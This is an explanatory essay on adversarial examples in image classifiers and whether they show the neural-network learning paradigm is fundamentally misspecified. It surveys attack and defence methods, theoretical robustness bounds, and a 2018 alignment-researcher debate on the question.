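# Does adversarial vulnerability show that a learning paradigm is fundamentally misspecified?

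## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The best-studied cases are photographs. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, label a panda as a gibbon. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and found them for every network they examined. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that after more than a decade of work on defences there is still no consensus on the cause and no strong general defence.

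Some people conclude that the learning paradigm is at fault. The paradigm is the combination of the data, the objective (the quantity that training lowers), the type of model, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model). Others blame just one of these parts, expect that scaling up the same parts will fix the problem, or doubt that any learner could do better.

### How an attack works

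A neural network computes its answer using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker can apply the same calculus to an image by holding the weights fixed and computing how to change each colour value to increase the loss.

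Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled the original correctly with 57.7% confidence. They moved every colour value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

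$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Take a single unit that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a change of 3% per value shifts the sum by nearly a hundred times the average weight. Random noise shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, about half the images were still classified correctly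 under random noise that left them hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. This distance, the largest change to any single value, is called $L_\infty$. Some experiments instead use $L_2$, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

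The standard way to spend a budget well is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the "projection".
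5. Go back to the gradient computation, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Nobody can search every picture within 8/255 of a photograph, so a published figure is an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. Salvatore and colleagues report typical results for a network without any defence, with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% robust accuracy.

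### Training against the attack

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each example. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on those worst cases. In practice, this method, called adversarial training, runs PGD on each batch of pictures, replaces the originals with the altered pictures, keeps the labels, and takes a normal gradient step on the weights.

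The method depends on PGD coming close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around a single picture. The runs ended at many different altered pictures but with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, though they allowed that rare, worse cases might exist that such an attacker would not find.

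On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network classified 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. On unaltered pictures it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after standard training. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they ran.

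### What "misspecified" means

Many functions fit any finite set of examples, so the examples alone don't determine which one a learner ends up with. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these functions over others that fit equally well. Zack Davis's 2024 post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* illustrates this with a toy problem from Justin Gilmer and colleagues. The data are points on two spheres with a common centre in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. A network restricted to ellipsoidal boundaries was trained on a million points and then made no mistakes on ten million new ones. Yet most of the axes of its ellipsoid were the wrong length, so the boundary cut through one sphere or the other, and an attacker could find points on the wrong side. A rule based on distance from the centre would also have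 fit the data, and it would have been right everywhere.

A recipe is misspecified if success by its own measure does not produce the function its designers intended. The sphere network fits this definition because it was essentially perfect on the test it had to pass, yet it did not learn the intended function. A classifier that did badly on ordinary test pictures would not be evidence of misspecification, because it would have failed by the recipe's own measure.

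"Fundamentally" is harder to define. A learning paradigm can be misspecified in a single part that can be replaced. Calling it fundamentally misspecified means that no such replacement can fix the problem while the core stays the same, where the core is usually taken to be neural networks fitted to examples by gradient descent.

### The argument

Put as premises, the case against the paradigm runs like this:

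1. The failures persist across models and tasks.
2. Repairs do not generalise beyond the attacks for which people designed them.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the recipe prefers the wrong functions: ones that agree with the intended function on ordinary inputs and depart from it close by.

It follows that the fault lies in the recipe itself and that patching individual networks will not remove it.

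There was early evidence that the failures persist. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves with no pictures in common, trained separate networks on them, and found that many pictures altered to fool one network also fooled another. An attack built against one model is said to transfer when it also works on a separately trained model. These attacks transferred only partially. Pictures built against one small network raised the error of a somewhat larger one to 6.6%, and the reverse attack produced 20.3%, but larger random noise produced no errors in either. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried some obvious defenses. An ensemble of twelve networks, which averages its members' answers, still got 91.1% of the attacked digits wrong, and a model that also learned to represent the digits themselves got 97.5% wrong. Later work found related failures in programs that play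 Go at superhuman level.

Results on the one-step fast-gradient attack bear on the second premise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast-gradient examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the same attack with large budgets, the networks overfitted to it and showed no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD also had limits, since their digit classifier, trained with a budget of 0.3, resisted attacks up to that budget but failed sharply just beyond it.

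Researchers have inferred a flaw in the learning paradigm from adversarial examples since the field began. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots", and Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks sound only from the expected direction. But the second paper gives little support to the conclusion that the paradigm is fundamentally misspecified. Goodfellow and colleagues called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because a network with a hidden layer can at least represent a robust function, which a plain linear classifier cannot, and they saw an opportunity to fix the flaw.

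The first premise is also in tension with the conclusion. Linear classifiers, which are far older and simpler than deep networks, have adversarial examples too. The more kinds of model fail in the same way, the more likely it is that something they share causes the failure, and that may be the images or the difficulty of the task rather than the paradigm. Showing that the paradigm is at fault requires a comparison with a learner outside it that does the same task without failing, and the usual candidate is human vision.

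### Five explanations and what they predict

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it succeeds only if its own explanation, one of the five below, is better than the other four.

The simplest rival explanation is that the training objective is at fault. Average error on unaltered examples doesn't account for how the model behaves on inputs close to them. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that nothing in ordinary supervised training asks for a function that withstands adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues likewise concluded that something must be added to training for low average error before it can produce robust models.

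Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), explain adversarial vulnerability by the data instead. Photographs contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a change within the budget can reverse. Using them makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) points out that, on this account, vulnerability need not indicate a flaw in the model or the training procedure.

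The argument requires adversarial vulnerability to come from the inductive bias of the architecture and optimiser. Goodfellow and colleagues propose a mechanism. Engineers build networks out of nearly linear parts because gradient descent trains those parts easily, but near-linearity also lets small changes to the input add up. They wrote that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They compared such networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a stored prototype. One of these got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. However, it generalised poorly, and deeper versions did not train well. Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity cannot be the full explanation, because attacks in many steps beat attacks in one, which would not happen if the loss rose in a straight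 line.

Perhaps the paradigm is sound, but robustness requires more data and larger models. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two well-separated clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD assigned every digit to the same class, although standard training could make the same network accurate. Larger networks reached lower loss on attacked pictures.

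The last explanation is that any learner would be vulnerable, so the paradigm is not at fault. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues derive limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, but they call their title question ill-posed because the limits depend on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn add a computational limit. A robust classifier may exist, and a modest amount of data may be enough to identify it, even though no efficient algorithm can find it. They also answer the claim that no robust classifier exists for photographs with the standard reply that people seem to be one.

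Bubeck and colleagues sort the possibilities into four mutually exclusive cases: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The five explanations here are instead based on the ingredients of the recipe. They make different predictions, but they can combine. For example, a non-robust feature in the data does harm only if the objective rewards its use and the learner picks it up.

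| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it | If it is right, the paradigm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error objective | Changing only the objective makes the same networks robust | Failures that remain after adversarial training, inside the budget used for training | Misspecified in one replaceable part |
| Data | Models trained on the same data share failures; standard training on data without non-robust features gives robust models | Vulnerability on data that contain no non-robust features | In need of different data, with model and optimiser unchanged |
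| Inductive bias of architecture and optimiser | With data and objective fixed, vulnerability varies with the type of model or optimiser; adversarial training protects against little beyond the changes it covers | Robustness that extends to kinds of change absent from training | Misspecified at the root |
| Too little capacity or data | Under adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising with model size and data and approaches ordinary accuracy | A plateau well below ordinary accuracy, or below human performance | Sound but undersupplied |
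| Limits on any learner | Every learner, people included, fails at similar budgets | One learner of any kind that does the task robustly at the same budget | Not to blame |

### The 2018 exchange and two later readings

Two of these explanations clashed in a 2018 discussion of how to build safe AI by training on human-labelled examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was commenting on a summary of the research plans of Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the function departs from what its designers intended, as adversarial examples do in image classifiers. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". He did not expect Ian Goodfellow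 to have a competitive, squiggle-free form of supervised learning by the time anyone was trying to build general AI with machine learning, though he said he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it.

Christiano replied that he did not really know what "squiggles" meant, and made a prediction in plainer terms. He said the smallest network that classifies every slightly altered picture correctly is probably bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and that the bigger one needs more data. With a large enough network and enough data, he expected that adversarial training would probably work. He asked, "Do you want to make the opposite prediction?" He added that his own plans required a model that never failed catastrophically, not one that matched the intended function perfectly. Such a model could keep a wide margin around anything irreversible.

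Yudkowsky attributed the problem to inductive bias, while Christiano expected enough capacity and data, together with a changed objective, to fix it. Neither view is easy to test. Christiano did not say how much is "enough", and Yudkowsky claimed only that a "powerful intelligence" could find the squiggles. Such an intelligence may be a better attacker than any that researchers have tried. Yudkowsky's forecast of how long the problem would last has done well so far, but this is weak evidence that he was right about the cause, since a shortage of capacity and data would also have made the problem persist.

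Davis returned to the exchange in 2024 and asked whether gradient descent is "too dumb" or "too smart". On the "dumb" reading, training settles on the first function that fits the data, including its quirks, much as a hastily written program can pass its tests and fail elsewhere. Davis thought the transfer of adversarial examples between networks was evidence against this, because different hasty programs would be unlikely to have the same bug. A reader replied that people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug. On the "smart" reading, training finds real patterns that people overlook, and the tests are at fault. Davis took the sphere problem as evidence that training is dumb to some extent. But in newer experiments, pictures built to mislead adversarially trained networks also misled people, which inclined him towards Christiano's side. To his "inexpert eyes", these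 results suggested that better and perhaps more resource-intensive methods could remove the squiggles, and that adversarial examples are no "fundamental indictment" of the paradigm.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, disagreed in a reply to the post. Adversarial training seemed to him to be "merely patching symptoms" because it makes a model rely less on certain features without changing what made the model rely on them. He cited as evidence that classifiers rely on fine pixel-level detail more than people do, and that they answer confidently even when an object's detail and overall shape suggest different answers. Another commenter replied that the reliance on fine detail decreases as models get larger. A very large vision model favored shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Wei Dai wondered whether scale had caused the improvement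 or whether engineers had been aiming at the benchmark.

His other objection, which does not depend on image statistics, is that adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the altered inputs. With photographs, the trainer gets both by assuming that a small enough change doesn't change the label. But if a model is learning whether outcomes are good, and the "attacker" is a powerful system searching for outcomes that score well, nobody can specify the permitted changes or copy the label from a similar case. Asking people for each label would be slow, and people may be fooled by adversarial examples too. This is a serious objection to adversarial training as a route to safe AI, but it is less relevant to what causes adversarial examples in image classifiers.

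### Repair or departure?

Adversarial training is itself gradient descent, as Davis points out, so it matters whether its results count for or against the paradigm.

Adversarial training can reasonably be called a repair within the existing paradigm, because the networks, the labels and the optimiser stay the same. Trainers routinely add altered copies of their pictures, and when Mądry and colleagues cropped and flipped theirs at random, nobody considered that a new paradigm. The argument that it is a departure rests on the set $S$ of permitted changes. The training data don't show which changes leave the right answer the same, so a person has to supply that knowledge about human perception, which standard training never receives. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that cropping and flipping imitate pictures a model may well encounter, while adversarial changes are unlikely to occur naturally.

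It is more useful to answer the question separately for each part of the paradigm. Adversarial training changes the objective but keeps the standard type of model and optimiser. Its gains therefore support the claim that the average-error objective is misspecified, but they are evidence against the claim that gradient descent on neural networks is misspecified.

The digit classifier that collapsed just past a budget of 0.3 failed on inputs that its training objective did not cover. This is what one would expect if the learner's inductive bias did little to extend the protection, and it fits Wei Dai's description of a patch. The CIFAR-10 network, however, misclassified more than half of the attacked test pictures at a budget of 8, the same budget used in its training objective. The average-error objective's omission of attacked inputs therefore cannot explain these errors. The remaining possible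 causes are capacity, data, inductive bias, or a limit that no learner could pass.

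## Mathematical results on which part of the learning setup is to blame

Mathematicians have proved that adversarial vulnerability can result from limits that apply to every learner, the average-error objective, a shortage of data or capacity, the computing time that robust learning takes, or the learner's inductive bias. These theorems don't contradict one another, because each concerns its own idealised problem. A theorem can explain failures on photographs only if photographs meet its assumptions.

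### Limits on every learner

When $n$ is large, any cut that divides the surface of a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions in half lies close to almost all of the surface. In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the cut, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Because of it, even a small region of the sphere can be close to nearly every point.

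Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, used this fact to prove a bound for their problem of telling two concentric spheres apart. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, $E$ the set of points there that it gets wrong, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. If $p$ is at least one half, then

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

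where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size spreads least when it grows by a fixed margin. On a sphere that shape is a cap, the piece beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only about 0.1 from the equator. So a model with 1% error has a mistake within about 0.1 of a typical point, however it arranges its mistakes.

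In the experiments, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the sphere, so that the right answer could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The researchers also trained networks of three different designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far from typical points as the theorem allows. On this problem, then, the networks were vulnerable because they made errors at all, not because those errors were unusually close to typical points.

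A robust classifier is still possible under the bound, which does not constrain a model with no errors. When trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, Gilmer and colleagues' ellipsoid network learned all 500 axes correctly and had no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Spheres* therefore links robustness to ordinary test error, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends this result to every data distribution with concentration of measure.

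Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the requirement that the model makes errors. Suppose a class of data lies on the unit sphere, its density is nowhere more than $V_c$ times the uniform density, and the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to that class. Then with probability at least

$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

a random member of the class is either misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different label. To prove this, they observe that the other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so that region reaches almost everything once it grows by $\varepsilon$. Only a tiny area is safe, and the class can fit at most $V_c$ times that area's share of its examples inside it. For data spread evenly in 500 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 95%.

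*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes between results about nearby inputs that change the classifier's answer and results about nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem above is of the first kind, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. If the true boundary between classes runs close to every point, the changed answer may be correct.

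Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a model of where pictures come from. A generator turns a list of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. It is smooth, in the sense that moving the list by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for any classifier

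$$P(r \le \eta) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}$$

where $r$ is the smallest change to a picture that alters the classifier's answer. Setting $\eta = 2L$ gives 83%. The argument is the same as on the sphere, because normal distributions have an isoperimetric inequality of their own. A short step in the space of random numbers crosses a class boundary, and a smooth generator turns it into a short step between pictures. When $d$ is large and $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, that step is small compared with the picture itself.

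Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree on such data must share adversarial changes on most inputs. Under these assumptions, any two accurate classifiers would share adversarial examples, whatever method produced the classifiers. This matters for the argument against the paradigm because that argument treats transfer between networks as a sign of a common flaw in how they learn.

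### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

For small photographs at the usual budget, the evidence is that they don't.

Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 random inputs to CIFAR-10 and computed their limit on robustness. Under this limit, any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the pictures by a change of at most 10% of the picture's length (its $L_2$ distance from an all-zero image). Actual networks were fooled by changes of about 0.02% with standard training and 0.2% with training against PGD, so even the adversarially trained network was about fifty times more fragile than the limit requires. Fawzi and colleagues also inferred that if human vision really does withstand small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

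A more direct test is to look for concentration of measure in the datasets themselves. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for a region that holds a given share of the pictures and takes in as few others as possible when expanded by the perturbation budget. If the data were concentrated as the theorems require, every such region would expand to cover nearly the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they found a region that grew from 14% of the pictures to 29%. They had chosen the starting share to match the ordinary error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network, on which attacks succeeded 53% of the time. The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits, where the expanded region held 8.3% of the pictures and attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time.

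Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among error regions bounded by a single flat cut. This raised the estimate of the robust accuracy that the geometry of CIFAR-10 permits at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. Nobody has built a classifier that reaches this figure. The estimate is for a hypothetical classifier that errs only inside the region, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that learning one may be much harder. Still, the geometric limit cannot explain why a network's robust accuracy stays below 50%, since the limit is above 93%.

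The theorem for images, as opposed to the one for spheres, treats a picture as a point in a cube. It has the further weakness that under $L_\infty$ it guarantees nothing at small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, for example, its formula gives a negative probability. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is weak for $L_\infty$ and shows by examples that this isn't a fault of the proof.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions is to blame. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged relative to the size of the image. Networks with standard training still became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which the researchers attributed to "the weakness of the training process". This is a rare case in which a theorem about every learner provides evidence against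 one training method. But CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values, even after adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the fundamental limit being lower for more varied images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its examples in a region of exponentially small volume. An input is safe from attack only if it lies more than $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary of its class's region, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume is within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves less than a ten-trillionth of its volume. Conversely, if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier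 exists. Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere where Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous and a linear classifier is robust. They take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images have this kind of structure.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, likewise says that whether the sphere results carry over depends on the structure of real data. The limits proved so far leave most of the failure on CIFAR-10 unexplained, but the question is still open for larger photographs.

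### An objective that rewards fragile features

In a toy model from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier is easy to find, but a fragile one scores better on the standard objective. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 features is weak, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label.

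A single weak feature gives the right answer only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.02 is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.04 can move that mean to 0.02 on the wrong side of zero, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The same attacker can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

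A learner that minimises average error should use every feature. By Bayes' rule, the best combination gives the strong feature a weight of about 2.9 and each weak feature a weight of 0.04. The resulting classifier is right on 99.2% of ordinary inputs and 9.8% of attacked ones. More data, a larger model or a better optimiser would only bring a learner closer to this classifier, because it has the lowest average error, which is what training minimises.

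However, the model makes the questionable assumption that the right answer stays the same after the attack, even though the weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the trade-off concerns a definition of adversarial example that can differ from theirs, though the two agree when small changes never alter the true label. With photographs, we rely on people's judgement to conclude that the label stays the same.

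The sphere problem doesn't need this stipulation, since the distance from the centre fixes the label. Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from weights that classified every point correctly, then continued standard training. The average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The network could therefore represent a correct solution, but lowering the average loss moved it away from one. This supports blaming the objective, although the same design reached a perfect solution when trained with an unlimited supply of fresh data.

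### How much data and how many parameters

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest support for the claim that robustness takes more data. Its example has two classes of points, each drawn from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, one centred on $\theta$ and the other on $-\theta$. The coordinates of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise $\sigma$ on each coordinate is much larger, of order $d^{1/4}$.

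A single example multiplied by its label can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the signal adds up over the coordinates to about $d$, while the noise largely cancels. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against its weight subtracts about $\varepsilon\sigma d$ from the sum. This amount exceeds the signal when $\varepsilon\sigma$ is above 1. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal is larger than the attack's effect when $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

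Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving one answer. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

In their second data model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class only slightly more often than chance. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a model that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning does. Thus the same number of examples can be too few for one type of model and enough for another, as the inductive-bias explanation predicts. Rounding also works on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but colour photographs have no such gap between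 values. On the digits, adding a rounding step to a network, with no other change, gave it close to the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly. The network was large enough to fit the attacked training pictures, so its failure to generalise points to data or inductive bias rather than to capacity.

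The best-known theorem about capacity is the "law of robustness" that Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Take $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with partly random labels, and a model with $p$ adjustable parameters of reasonable size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any such model that fits the examples more closely than the noise in the labels allows must satisfy

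$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$. Suppose each example gets one of two labels at random, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. On data with concentration of measure, the function stays close to its average, so its probability of matching the labels on all $n$ examples is only around $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so probably none of them fits unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

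Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. For the 60,000 training images, the law requires one million to ten million parameters if the images' effective dimension is between 15 and 150. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger images, the same reasoning gives at least ten billion to a hundred billion parameters. The networks researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet in 2021 had a hundred million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison "highly speculative", but it raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

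The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network that reaches the parameter count may still not be robust. It also concerns the fit to the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke describe its relation to robustness on new data as an open problem. This gap matters for CIFAR-10, where the network had already fitted its training pictures under attack but failed on the test pictures.

The proof also needs concentration of measure, the property that the CIFAR-10 estimates call into question, although Bubeck and Sellke allow for data made of several concentrated clusters. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proof depends on this assumption. Later researchers have removed it, but the resulting bounds can be weak. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives one bound for general data of order $n^{1/d}$. For 60,000 digits with 784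 pixels each, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01, so the bound hardly constrains anything.

The sphere results more directly support one of Christiano's predictions, that a network must be bigger to be always right than to be nearly always right. Gilmer and colleagues gave an ellipsoid network half the units it needed for a perfect solution and trained it on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was still only about one in a billion on the outer sphere and far lower on the inner one, so an ordinary test would not reveal that the network was too small to be perfect.

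### Tasks that no efficient learner can solve robustly

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that if a list of $N$ candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a number of examples proportional to $\log N$ is enough to find one that is nearly as robust. The learner attacks every candidate on the sample and keeps the one that does best. A poor candidate is unlikely to withstand attacks on many examples, so the sample needs to grow only slowly as the list gets longer. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem there are essentially $2^d$ candidates, so about $d$ examples suffice. But trying all of them is infeasible when $d$ is large, so the difficulty may be the computation needed to find a robust classifier.

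They then constructed a task for which it provably is. The inputs look like random noise except within a hidden subspace spanned by a few randomly chosen directions, where the two classes are far apart. Even there, the averages of the coordinates, their squares and many higher powers match those of noise, so summary statistics contain almost no information about where the subspace lies. A classifier built with knowledge of the subspace would be robust to large changes. An efficient learner can easily find a simple linear rule that works well on unaltered inputs but fails under small changes.

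The proof covers learners that get information about the data only through queries for averages, each answered with a small error. Gradient descent is one, since a gradient is an average over examples. Bubeck and colleagues showed that any such learner needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise. The result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as comparing an input with its nearest neighbour. A sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced this restriction on the learner with a standard cryptographic assumption. It also made the hidden classifier robust to changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

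If recognising photographs were like this, gradient descent would be no more at fault than any other practical method. But the task was built to be hard, and nothing in the proof suggests that the robust features of photographs are hidden in the same way. Human vision only partly answers the theorem, because it suggests that a robust classifier exists and runs quickly but gives little evidence of how much computation it takes to learn one from labelled pictures.

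Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a learning problem with a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find.

### What gradient descent prefers

None of the results so far shows that the inductive bias of gradient descent itself causes adversarial vulnerability, as the argument against the paradigm requires. Theorems about random networks come a little closer. If a single linear unit has $d$ random weights of variance $1/d$ and receives an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, its output is typically around 1 in size. Moving the input a distance of about 1 in the right direction reverses the output's sign. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, that distance is about a fiftieth of the input's length.

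Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, review papers that extend this to networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved it for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and later papers covered two-layer networks and then many networks of any fixed depth. These networks have random weights and are vulnerable before any training, so neither the data nor the objective can be the cause of their vulnerability. But training changes the weights, and Vardi and colleagues caution that results for random networks may not hold for trained ones.

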